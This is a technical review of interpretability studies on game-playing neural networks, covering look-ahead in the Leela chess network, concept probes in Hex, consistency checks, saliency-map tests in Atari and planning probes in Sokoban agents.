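For each puzzle, a program then does the following:

1. It makes a few hundred candidates, each with one change: a new pawn of either colour on an empty square, a pawn removed, or another piece moved to any empty square.
2. It discards illegal positions.
3. It keeps a candidate only if Leela now gives the old best move less than 10%.
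4. It discards candidates that lower the weak network's log-odds for that move, log[p/(1 − p)], by more than 0.2.
5. It discards candidates that Leela's value output rates as clearly better for the player, by more than 0.1 in win probability minus loss probability.
6. From what is left, it picks the candidate that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

Step 4 sets a strict cut-off: if the weak network gave the move 10% before the edit, it must still give it at least 8.3% afterwards. This removes obvious edits, such as one that puts an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the piece will land on. Step 5 removes edits that make some other move extremely good, for example by putting the opponent's queen where the player can take it. Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on any interpretability result, which reduces the risk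 that they picked the edits to suit their conclusion.

The paper's appendix requires edited positions to be legal, but not that a real game could have reached them. Its example of an illegal position is one where the opponent is in check on the player's turn. Step 1 can move a bishop from a light square to a dark one, which may leave a player with two dark-squared bishops and all eight pawns. This can't happen in a real game, because the second dark-squared bishop could only have come from a promoted pawn.

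The filter selects edits that matter to the strong network but have little effect on the weak one. Jenner and colleagues treat this as a way to target look-ahead, but the strong network is also about 280 times larger and may have memorised more patterns, so passing the filter doesn't show that look-ahead is involved. Evidence for look-ahead has to come from where in the network the edit has its effect. Patching with these positions gave unusually large effects on the square where the player's following move would land.

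Another weakness is that no solver or engine checks how the edits change the best move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes the edited boards as positions where the original move is no longer optimal, but the filter shows only that Leela stops favouring it. If an edit made Leela drop a move that still wins, the edit would pass. Running a strong engine on each edited position would distinguish such edits from those that do make the original move suboptimal.

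The choice of puzzles also limits the result. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Jenner and colleagues report weaker effects in the other puzzles, so their averages mostly describe sacrifices. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination square and found large differences between the types. The network component that mattered most in one type mattered less in the others, and in two types no single component of that kind mattered much.

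Keeping only puzzles that Leela solves makes sense for finding the correct line inside the network, but it leaves out a group of failures. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria to puzzles that a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong, and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves.

### Hex boards that force the issue

Lovering and colleagues built whole boards around a concept instead of editing existing ones. The simplest concept is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour are separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner takes the other and connects the pieces.

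The study uses nine concepts, all defined by patterns like this. Seven help a player make or block a connection: the bridge, three larger patterns in the interior, a guaranteed connection to an edge, and two kinds of ladder. The other two mark cells that aren't worth filling. A dead cell can't affect the result whichever colour fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

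To test the bridge, Lovering and colleagues place the pattern at random on a 9×9 board and join it to its owner's edges. They then extend the opponent's chain up to the pattern, so that the opponent will win if the owner fails to respond, and add the fewest random pieces that make the position valid. The opponent plays in one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent wins if it plays in the other and loses otherwise. The researchers test 21 saved versions of an AlphaZero-style agent on 100 such boards for each concept.

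The test positions have to require the agent to use the pattern to win, because its training rewards winning regardless of speed. In one position, Black could win at once, but in most of 100 runs the search chose a move that won a turn later. In another, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. When the researchers left out the opponent's threat, pass rates fell because the agent could ignore the pattern and still win. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the agent had not learned the concept.

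By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection concepts to win. The results from its play and from the probes differed mainly in timing. Play on the test boards began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes did, and both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues define the start of improvement as a 5% rise above the starting level. They conclude that the search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later by imitating the search. The policy on its own also passed the tests later than the search did. A behavioural test of the complete agent therefore can't show what the network has learned, because the answer may come from the search.

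The ladders were an exception, since probes could detect them easily even on the scrambled boards.

The agent also made useless moves into dead or captured cells in 25% of the tests for those concepts, and the probes did worse on those concepts too. This may reflect a gap in its knowledge, but unlike the other tests, these did not force the agent to use the concept. The agent played on against itself and failed if it ever filled the cell, even if the game was already decided and a wasted move could not change the result. A fairer test would use boards on which one wasted move loses.

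Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that had learned only to block might pass the connection tests, because the winning move in all of them also interrupts a chain that the opponent is about to complete. Pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, though, which suggests that the patterns matter as well. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent goes wrong on the same boards that a probe misclassifies, so the study doesn't show a causal link between the two kinds of error.

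The probes were most accurate in the last layers when the pattern was joined to the edges, so that using it won immediately, and in the middle layers when it wasn't. A claim that a network represents bridges "in layer 4" may therefore depend on small details of how the researcher built the boards.

### Tests that need only a relation

Sometimes nobody knows the right value of a position, but the rules determine how two values must be related. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write this as

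P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where P is a relation between the inputs, f is the model, and Q is a relation that the correct outputs must satisfy. If x₂ is x₁ with White and Black exchanged, for example, the player to move must have the same chances in both. Two different values prove that at least one is wrong, though not which one.

The four checks on Leela used 400 steps of search per position. Values range from −1 to 1 from the perspective of the player to move, so the sign should flip after each move. The table shows how often the two values being compared differed by more than a given amount.

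| Change to the position | Required relation | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange White and Black | Same value | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | Opposite sign | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | Opposite sign | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns or castling | Same value | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

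Large violations are rare, but some are serious. In one case, the estimated chance of winning differed by 69% between two equivalent boards. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%.

The rows aren't directly comparable. The first three use 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, while the last uses 200,000 random boards with eight pieces, which are rare in real games. The last row also compares each board with seven transformed copies and records the largest difference, which gives more chances to find a violation.

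The low figure for exchanging colours may be only weak evidence of what Leela learned. Jenner and colleagues explain that their version of the network receives pieces as "player" and "opponent", with the board turned to face the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped copy are nearly identical before the first layer. If the version Fluri and colleagues tested has the same encoding, most of its consistency on this check comes from the input format.

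Interpretability studies usually examine the network without search, and it is much less consistent that way than with search. With a single search step, playing the recommended move changed the value by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 3.2%. With 3,200 steps, these figures fell to 6.5% and under 0.01%. This is the only check for which Fluri and colleagues publish single-step results.

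Random sampling also understates the worst cases. When a genetic algorithm evolved boards to maximise the disagreement after a half turn, 0.2% to 0.5% of positions had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% for random boards at the same search budget.

Engines also fail these checks, which matters if an engine is used to find the right answer after an edit. For 4.7% of positions, Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network gave the position and its colour-exchanged copy values more than 0.25 apart. Stockfish's scale exaggerates such differences compared with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily rates positions as definite wins or losses. It would still be sensible to score both an edited position and its colour-exchanged copy, and to drop the edit if the two scores disagree.

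Researchers can use the symmetries of the Go board to test an interpretation. Rotating or reflecting a position gives an equivalent one, so if a channel in a Go network signals ladder breakers in general, rotating the board should rotate its signal. Channel 118 in Leela Zero, which Du linked to ladders running in one direction, would presumably fail this test, so its description should include the direction.

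### Checking saliency maps by changing the game

Researchers often explain what a game-playing agent is attending to with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

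Atrey and colleagues point out that most saliency methods alter pixels, for example by blurring a patch of the screen, and so produce images that the game could never draw. They instead changed the state of the game, using a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object and then draws the screen as usual. They tested three kinds of saliency map on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar.

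In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the valuable bricks behind it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting depended on the tunnel's location, so it can't support the popular claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. If that claim were true, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel when the tunnel is moved sideways. Instead, the highlighting was weaker when the bricks were shifted left and stronger when they were shifted right. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

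In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The researchers changed this number in four ways: resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random values, fixing it, and making it count down. All four changed the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, but the maps stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274, and only one of the four was statistically significant. The agent's play therefore depended on the displayed score, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not show how.

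The last experiment tested a hypothesis formed by watching episodes of Amidar, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The unedited recorded frames also showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance, so a simple count would have been enough to reject the hypothesis.

These experiments are good evidence against particular interpretations of saliency maps, but they don't show what the agents did learn. The Breakout agent may have seen tunnels mostly in a few places, so the change in highlighting when a tunnel was moved may partly reflect the agent's response to an unfamiliar screen.

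### Legal positions that play never reaches

Edited board positions have the same problem. A position can be legal and have a known right answer but still be unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's response may then show how it handles strange boards rather than how it normally plays.

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) shows how large this effect can be in Go. The attack adds one or two stones that don't affect the outcome and looks for a position where the agent then makes a serious mistake. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search, and more than 58% against agents that ran 50 search simulations. In one example, two extra stones made KataGo switch from its best move, E1, to E11.

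These are success rates for an attack that searches for the worst stones, so a random edit would do much less damage. But Jenner and colleagues also search, through a few hundred edits per puzzle, for one that changes Leela's move a lot and the weak network's hardly at all. An edit could do that by exploiting a quirk of Leela or by making a deep tactical difference. Quirks could account for some of their results but probably don't explain all of them, since there is no obvious reason why a quirk would have its effect on the square of a future move.

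The position's history can cause similar trouble. Leela normally receives the last eight board states, but an edited position has no real history. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current board, and inventing a valid sequence. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The retrained network plays as well as the original, and the parts they had already interpreted seemed to work as before, but this last observation is informal, and their results strictly describe the retrained network.

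Requiring that a real game could reach the edited position would help, but it isn't enough. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes earlier work in which opponents, through legal play, used simple strategies that acted as adversarial examples against AlphaZero-type policy networks, though amateur Go players could easily counter them.

A control with neutral edits would measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the position. For every edit that changes the best move, the researcher makes another of the same kind, such as adding a pawn elsewhere, that has no important effect according to an engine. If the network's output changes almost as much after the neutral edits, the main result mostly reflects disturbance. Lovering and colleagues use a related control for their probes. Their boards without a concept have the same pieces as the boards with it, but the pieces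 that form the pattern are scattered. They acknowledge that neither kind of board necessarily occurs when the agent plays itself.

Researchers can also avoid artificial positions where possible. The checks on forced and recommended moves compare a position from a real game with one that follows from it by a legal move, so neither board needs editing. Researchers have less control this way, because a move changes whose turn it is and they can't choose which single fact will differ.

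An agent with a memory is harder to test this way. If a box in Sokoban jumps to another square halfway through an episode, the agent's memory still reflects the old board, and its next move may depend on the mismatch. For this reason, Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work poorly when the game state is edited repeatedly for a recurrent agent. Editing the level before the first move is cleaner because the agent has nothing to remember yet.

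## Optimal lines of play and look-ahead in chess networks

In one Lichess puzzle, White's knight jumps to g6 with check, and Black's only reply is to capture it with the h-pawn. The capture opens the h-file, so White's rook can move to h4 and give checkmate. The recorded line gives a label for each move: the first lands on g6, the second also lands on g6, and the third lands on h4. (This research counts each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is White's second.)

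Jenner and colleagues use this puzzle as their running example. Given the starting position, Leela's policy network outputs probabilities for the first move only, in a single pass and without search. It might choose the knight move because such sacrifices often work against a king in that position, in which case its activations would not need to contain any information about h4. Researchers can use the recorded line to check whether the activations contain this information.

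The network does no search itself, but its developers trained it to match the results of searches run by an earlier Leela network. Representing later moves could therefore have helped it in training.

Lichess generates its puzzles from human games using heuristics and computer analysis, so most recorded lines are engine estimates, although a short program can prove those that end in a quick checkmate. The player has only one winning move at each turn, but the opponent may have several reasonable replies, each calling for a different third move, so it matters that Jenner and colleagues' filter favours puzzles with an obvious reply.

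The filter also keeps only puzzles where Leela would play all of the player's moves correctly, so the third-move label is both the best move and the move Leela would play later. If a probe predicts this label, we can't tell whether the network represents the best move or its own future choice. To separate the two, we would need puzzles where Leela plays the right first move but would play the wrong third move.

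### Information on the third move's square

The Leela network in this study is a transformer that keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists through 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information flows from one to the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. The network scores a move using only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores information about future moves in the lists for those moves' squares.

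They tested this by patching activations from the edited copy of each puzzle into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measuring how much the log-odds of the winning move fell.

In the early layers, the edited square matters most, since the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the first move's landing square matters most, since the network takes the move's score from there. In between, the third move's landing square becomes important. Patching it after layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because the largest of 61 effects will often be large by chance.

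This result alone doesn't prove that Leela represents a later move, because the square h4 would also matter in a network that only recorded where the rook could go on the current board. Two experiments with attention heads help rule out this alternative.

The first uses heads whose weights follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 in the network. If the third move is a rook move to h4, for example, they cut the flow of information out of h4 in the rook heads, leaving only the link to the rook's current square. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the first move by at least 1.5 (such as from 50% to 18%). Cutting the same flow in heads for other pieces, or out of a random square, had little effect. The rook isn't on h4 yet, so this is hard to explain unless Leela computes what the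 rook would do from there. The experiment covers only puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move, where there are further consequences to compute.

The second experiment tests head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), which had the largest average effect when the researchers patched one head at a time. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Overall, this had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square loses its importance after about layer 11 and the first move's square becomes important instead.

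The probe copies the structure of this head. If *h_y* is the list of numbers for square *y*, and *t₁* and *t₃* are the landing squares of the first and third moves, the probe computes

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_{t₁} + c)

The learned matrices *U* and *V* each reduce a square's 768 numbers to 32, and softmax turns the resulting scores for the 64 squares into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from. Jenner and colleagues report predicting the third move with 92% accuracy, although their published accuracy curve is for its landing square. Accuracy peaks after layer 12. The same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%.

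The comparison with the random copy shows that the probe isn't working out the third move by itself, but not that predicting the move requires a strong player. A probe on a mid-strength trained network would test that. If it did nearly as well, ordinary tactical knowledge about which squares are dangerous might account for most of the 92%.

### Effects of selecting the puzzles

Only 2.5% of the original puzzles passed the filter. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was most likely, so their results don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in general. They don't claim that it does so in every position.

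In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the reply lands on the first move's square, as in the g6 example, up from 47% before filtering. This is probably because the weak network tends to miss sacrifices. In the remaining 17%, the effects were similar but smaller, except for L12H12. Zeroing that head's one special weight had less effect than zeroing its other 4,095, so the head may be doing something else in those positions.

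Cruz numbered the landing squares in order of first appearance. The g6 puzzle is a 112 puzzle because its first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a new one.

| Type | Where the first three moves land | Heads with a clear effect when patched |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | First two on one square, third elsewhere | L12H12 (average fall in log-odds of 0.73) |
| 111 | All on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
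| 122 | Second and third on one square | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

So the best-understood part of the mechanism applies mainly to one type of tactic, which the filter happens to favour. Even within 112 puzzles, L12H12 matters much more when the line ends in checkmate. If Jenner and colleagues had filtered for another kind of difficulty, they might have found a different head, or none that stood out.

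### Longer lines

Cruz also extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square strongly affected the first move in some types of puzzle, such as 11223, where the player sacrifices a piece on one square and then another on a second square, but had almost no effect in others, such as 11233. Cruz proposes that the same mechanism handles every stage of a line. L12H12 responds when two consecutive moves share a square and the player's next move lands elsewhere, whether these are moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. Cruz lists 12334 as an exception.

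The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. It comes from about 2,200 puzzles that passed a looser filter, which let the weak network assign the first move up to 20% probability and didn't require the opponent's reply to be obvious. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but a safer claim is that its representation of moves up to five ahead influences its choice.

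### Correct moves that the last layer discards

These experiments use only puzzles that Leela solves. To study failures, Sandmann and colleagues read a move choice out of each layer. To read layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the later rescaling steps, and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. The method has no trained parameters, so unlike some other readouts, it can't learn to predict the final answer.

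They then had the 16 resulting players compete against one another, each always playing its top move. The table gives some of the ratings, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer read out | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (final output) | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises sharply from layer 12, which contains L12H12. The middle layers can still compute useful information during this plateau. The patching experiments showed important information on the third move's square after layer 10, where the readout can't use it to score the first move. The ratings therefore measure how much of the network's computation has reached the squares of the move to be played.

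Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if a middle layer of Leela ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Among 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those Leela solved. For the 8,648 forgotten puzzles that passed Jenner and colleagues' filter, Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. In 68.3% of them, Leela's final choice was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. In 97.0% of cases, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

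A middle layer could sometimes solve a puzzle without look-ahead, because the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves and the solutions to these puzzles are mostly checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues respond with two findings. First, 63.4% of forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last layer's attention heads, so in those cases the correct move was lost in the final feed-forward step, which updates each square's numbers without using information from other squares. Second, the look-ahead experiments gave similar results on forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

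This is good evidence that look-ahead is present in many forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't show that look-ahead produced the correct answer in most of them. The most direct test used the puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the single L12H12 weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these. In the rest, either the information also reached the first move's square by other routes or the move ranked first for some other reason.

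The researchers suspected that the last layer rejects good moves because the network favours safe play. Its later layers increasingly favour moves that improve Stockfish 8's scores for the player's king safety and for fewer enemy threats. Steering the activations after layer 13 to put less weight on enemy threats recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

The results on the 10,000 ordinary puzzles weaken this evidence that a preference for safety suppresses solutions the network has already found. On these puzzles, steering led Leela to solve 519 that it had failed and to fail 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Leela had failed about 1,140 puzzles, so these percentages imply that about 450 were forgotten and 690 had never been solved. By this arithmetic, no layer had solved about 45%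 of the newly solved puzzles. Steering seems to make Leela bolder in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a bold one. A preference for safety probably contributes to the failures, but the 62.4% recovery rate overstates how specifically steering restores forgotten solutions.

Leela's network is trained to imitate search, so it could fail a puzzle because the search fails too. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search from training on each forgotten puzzle and found that, on average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The network would therefore have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. With a large enough search budget, the full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles, so testing only the full engine might miss the network's failure.

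Finding a correct line inside a network is therefore a poor basis for predicting its move. A failed puzzle is also weak evidence that the network missed the solution, since the network may have represented it and still played another move.

### Circuits built from sparse features

The experiments so far test particular squares and heads that the researchers had reason to suspect. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* attempts to trace everything that contributes to a move. It studies BT4, a larger Leela network that solves 97.0% of mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search. The researchers trained a sparse substitute for each attention and feed-forward step. Each substitute imitates the step's output using 16,384 possible features, about 30 of which are active on any square.

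To build a circuit for a move *m*, they remove one active feature at a time and record the change in the move's probability:

effect(f, m) = P(m with f removed) − P(m)

They keep the features with the largest effects, up to 200 in the main example. They then remove each one in turn and link it to every later feature whose activation changes by more than a tenth.

The rules of chess can be used to check what a feature responds to. One feature is active on squares that hold an enemy knight. Its precision (how often the description holds when the feature is active) and its recall (how often the feature is active when the description holds) are both 100%. Descriptions of tactics fit less well. The feature named for an enemy queen threatening checkmate has a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 10.0%. Another, named for squares where the player's own queen or rook can give checkmate, was checked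 only against a rule about giving check, although a program can easily test for checkmate.

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. The next table shows how several changes affected the probability of the mating move.

| Change | Probability of the mate |
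|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the flow from d3 to h7 in three features that carry the bishop's control | 23.4% |
| Copy the feature for "an enemy rook covers this square" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

We can work out from the rules how a good player should respond to each change. Without the bishop's support, the queen could be captured on h7, so the probability should fall, and it does, by only about five points. If a black rook really covered h7, the move would no longer be mate, so the second fall also makes sense. The g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate, and its large influence is a mistake by the network. Without the rules, we would know only that BT4's choice depends on all three, not that one of the dependencies is unjustified.

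The study reports a much larger fall, to 0.7%, after steering the bishop features by a factor of −2. A factor of −1 removes a feature's contribution, and −2 reverses its sign. The result shows that the direction affects the move, but it overstates how much the network relies on these features in the original position.

The proposed explanation for the g2 mistake is that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which favours cautious moves. The interventions supporting this explanation had small effects. Steering against a feature for queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by 3.6 points, compared with about 62 points for removing the pawn detector. Copying a rook-threat feature onto g7 lowered the probability of the competing pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. The detector clearly matters, but most of the path from it to the wrong move is still unexplained.

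The researchers also traced a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook move to h4. The circuit for the knight move includes a group of rook-attack features on h4, which feed into the representation of g6 through later attention features. This agrees with the account by Jenner and colleagues, who used a different method on a different Leela network. However, this is only one position, and the substitutes reproduce the original steps imperfectly, accounting for only a little over 60% of the variation in a step's output in some layers. A circuit may therefore leave out parts of the computation.

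### Whether Leela searches

The evidence that Leela represents good third moves is strong for puzzles that pass the filter, and several different interventions show that the representation affects the first move. The claim that Leela searches is stronger, because search also requires comparing several lines. Jenner and colleagues followed one line in each puzzle and say they didn't test this comparison.

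Cruz tested whether Leela considers alternative moves, using puzzles with two plausible first moves. Leela had to give each move at least 30% probability and be confident about how both lines continued. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the log-odds of the first move in the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives.

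The increase has a simpler explanation. Suppose that two moves, A and B, have scores a and b and share nearly all the probability. The log-odds of A are then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = a − b

Anything that lowers b raises the log-odds of A by the same amount, even if the network never compares the two lines. Cruz's result does show that the network represents later moves from two lines at once, and that the representation of each line supports that line's first move. The puzzle groups were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

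The BT4 study reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, and removing a feature affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. The researchers call this parallel reasoning. Some separation is inevitable because the network computes each move's score from that move's own squares.

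The evidence for search is weakest for the opponent's replies. Cruz found that patching the squares of the second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's, although probes could predict both moves well. But the puzzles had been filtered for obvious replies, so a search had little to work out. Jenner and colleagues also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network wouldn't make the player's first move look worse.

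A better test would use mates in two, where a short program can check every line. In some positions, Black has two replies and White needs a different mating move against each. If Leela searches, removing its representation of either mating move should sharply lower the probability it gives White's first move, because Black would choose the reply that escapes. In other positions, Black has one reply and White has two ways to give mate, so removing the representation of one should make little difference. A network that only adds up signs of a promising attack would respond to the removal in much the same way in both kinds of position.

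Cruz found ten puzzles of the second kind. In the one with the strongest effect, both mating moves added to the support for the first move through head L12H12. This looks more like adding up evidence than like search, although the head's contribution was small and one puzzle can't settle this. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

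## Reading plans from Sokoban agents

In the chess puzzles, the recorded line was both the best play and the play Leela would have chosen, so a probe couldn't distinguish the two. Best play and the agent's choice are easier to tell apart in Sokoban, where agents sometimes make a level unsolvable. For example, a level might have a walled floor of two rows and four columns, with squares a1 to d1 along the bottom and a2 to d2 above them. The box is on b1, the target is on d1 and the agent is on b2. The shortest solution takes four moves. The agent goes left to a2, down to a1, then right twice, pushing the box to c1 and then to d1.

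Suppose the agent instead goes right to c2, down to c1 and then left. This pushes the box into the corner at a1, and the level is lost because the agent can't pull. A solver would label b1 "right" in the starting position, since that is the winning push. But Bush and colleagues, like Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, take their labels from the agent's own later behaviour, so the correct label on b1 for this agent is "left".

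Irreversible pushes like this one make planning worthwhile. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. An agent that always went for the nearest reward would sometimes push a box onto a convenient target and block the route to another target. The mistake might not reduce its reward until dozens of moves later.

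### The DRC agent

Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC architecture in 2019. The network first turns the picture of the board into 32 numbers per square. Three layers then each update a grid-shaped memory, called the cell state, and an output of the same size. To update a square, a layer combines the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output, reading each only at that square and its eight neighbours. Learned gates control how much old memory the layer keeps and how much new information it adds. The same weights apply at every square.

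If i_t is the encoded board at move t and s is the memory of all three layers, the network computes

s_{t,0} = s_{t−1}, s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n−1}) for n = 1, 2, 3

Each value of n is one internal step, or tick. Three ticks through three layers give nine sequential layers of computation before every move. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue unfinished computation while the agent walks. Information spreads one square per layer, but every layer also receives a summary of the whole board on each tick. After the third tick, a final block combines all the squares into move probabilities and a value.

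The two groups trained separate agents on Boxoban, a public set of generated levels with four boxes each. Bush and colleagues' agent solved 97.3% of new levels from the "unfiltered" set. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about eight times as long, and it solved 99.3% of that set and 76.6% of the "medium" set. Guez and colleagues built the harder sets from levels that increasingly strong DRC networks failed to solve. The difficulty labels therefore reflect what is hard for this kind of network, which is one reason to measure difficulty with a solver.

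### Two labels on a small level

Bush and colleagues give every square two labels, each with five classes. Box push direction, already described, is the direction in which the next box will leave the square, or "never" if none will. Agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square (left, right, above or below), or "never" if it won't step there again in the episode.

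If the agent solves the small level in four moves, the labels in the starting position are as follows.

| Square | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| a2 | from the right | never |
| a1 | from above | never |
| b1 | from the left | right |
| c1 | from the left | right |
| b2, c2, d2, d1 | never | never |

The agent starts on b2 but never steps onto it again, so b2 gets "never". The box ends on d1 and stays there, so d1 also gets "never". The labels describe only the future, and they change as the agent moves. After the third move, with the box on c1 and the agent on b1, every square except c1 has "never" for both labels.

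Taufeeque and colleagues use the same label for boxes, but for the agent they label a square with the direction in which the agent will next leave it. On the small level, a2 would be "down" instead of "from the right".

Even a complete set of correct labels does not fully specify a plan. If two boxes will cross the same square, its label covers only the next one to cross, and the labels don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this and train extra probes to predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next.

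Bush and colleagues also tried other labels. Probes did somewhat worse at predicting the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction from which a box arrives. This fits the rules of the game, because an agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. Predicting only whether the agent or a box would use a square, without the direction, was just slightly easier, so the network seems to encode the directions as well.

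Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network stores a list of actions in order. They used probes that read a whole layer, with 10,240 weights, to predict the action the agent would take one to ten moves later. These probes were only a little more accurate than probes on the raw board. They conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that the agent plans with such a list. I think this is too strong, because a failed linear probe shows only that the list isn't linearly readable in a single layer. But the contrast with the much smaller per-square probes is good evidence that a map of the board is a more natural description of the agent's plan.

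### How well the probes forecast the agent

The table gives macro F1 for Bush and colleagues' probes, averaged from their published scores for each class. The narrow probes read one square, and the wide ones read the 3×3 block around it.

| Label | Probe reads | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach | 3×3 block | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
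| Box push | one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push | 3×3 block | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The narrow raw-board probe is a weak baseline because its only input is the contents of one square. Almost all of its score comes from the class "never". Widening the block of squares the probe reads doubles the raw-board scores but changes the layer 2 scores by only two or three points. This suggests that the network stores information about what will happen on a square mostly at that square.

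A linear function of nine squares can't trace a route, so even the wide raw-board probe couldn't be expected to solve Sokoban. Beating it shows that the network has done some computation that the probe couldn't. At least some of this computation seems to come from training, since Bush and colleagues fitted new probes to versions of the agent saved every million moves early in training, and the scores rose from earlier versions to later ones.

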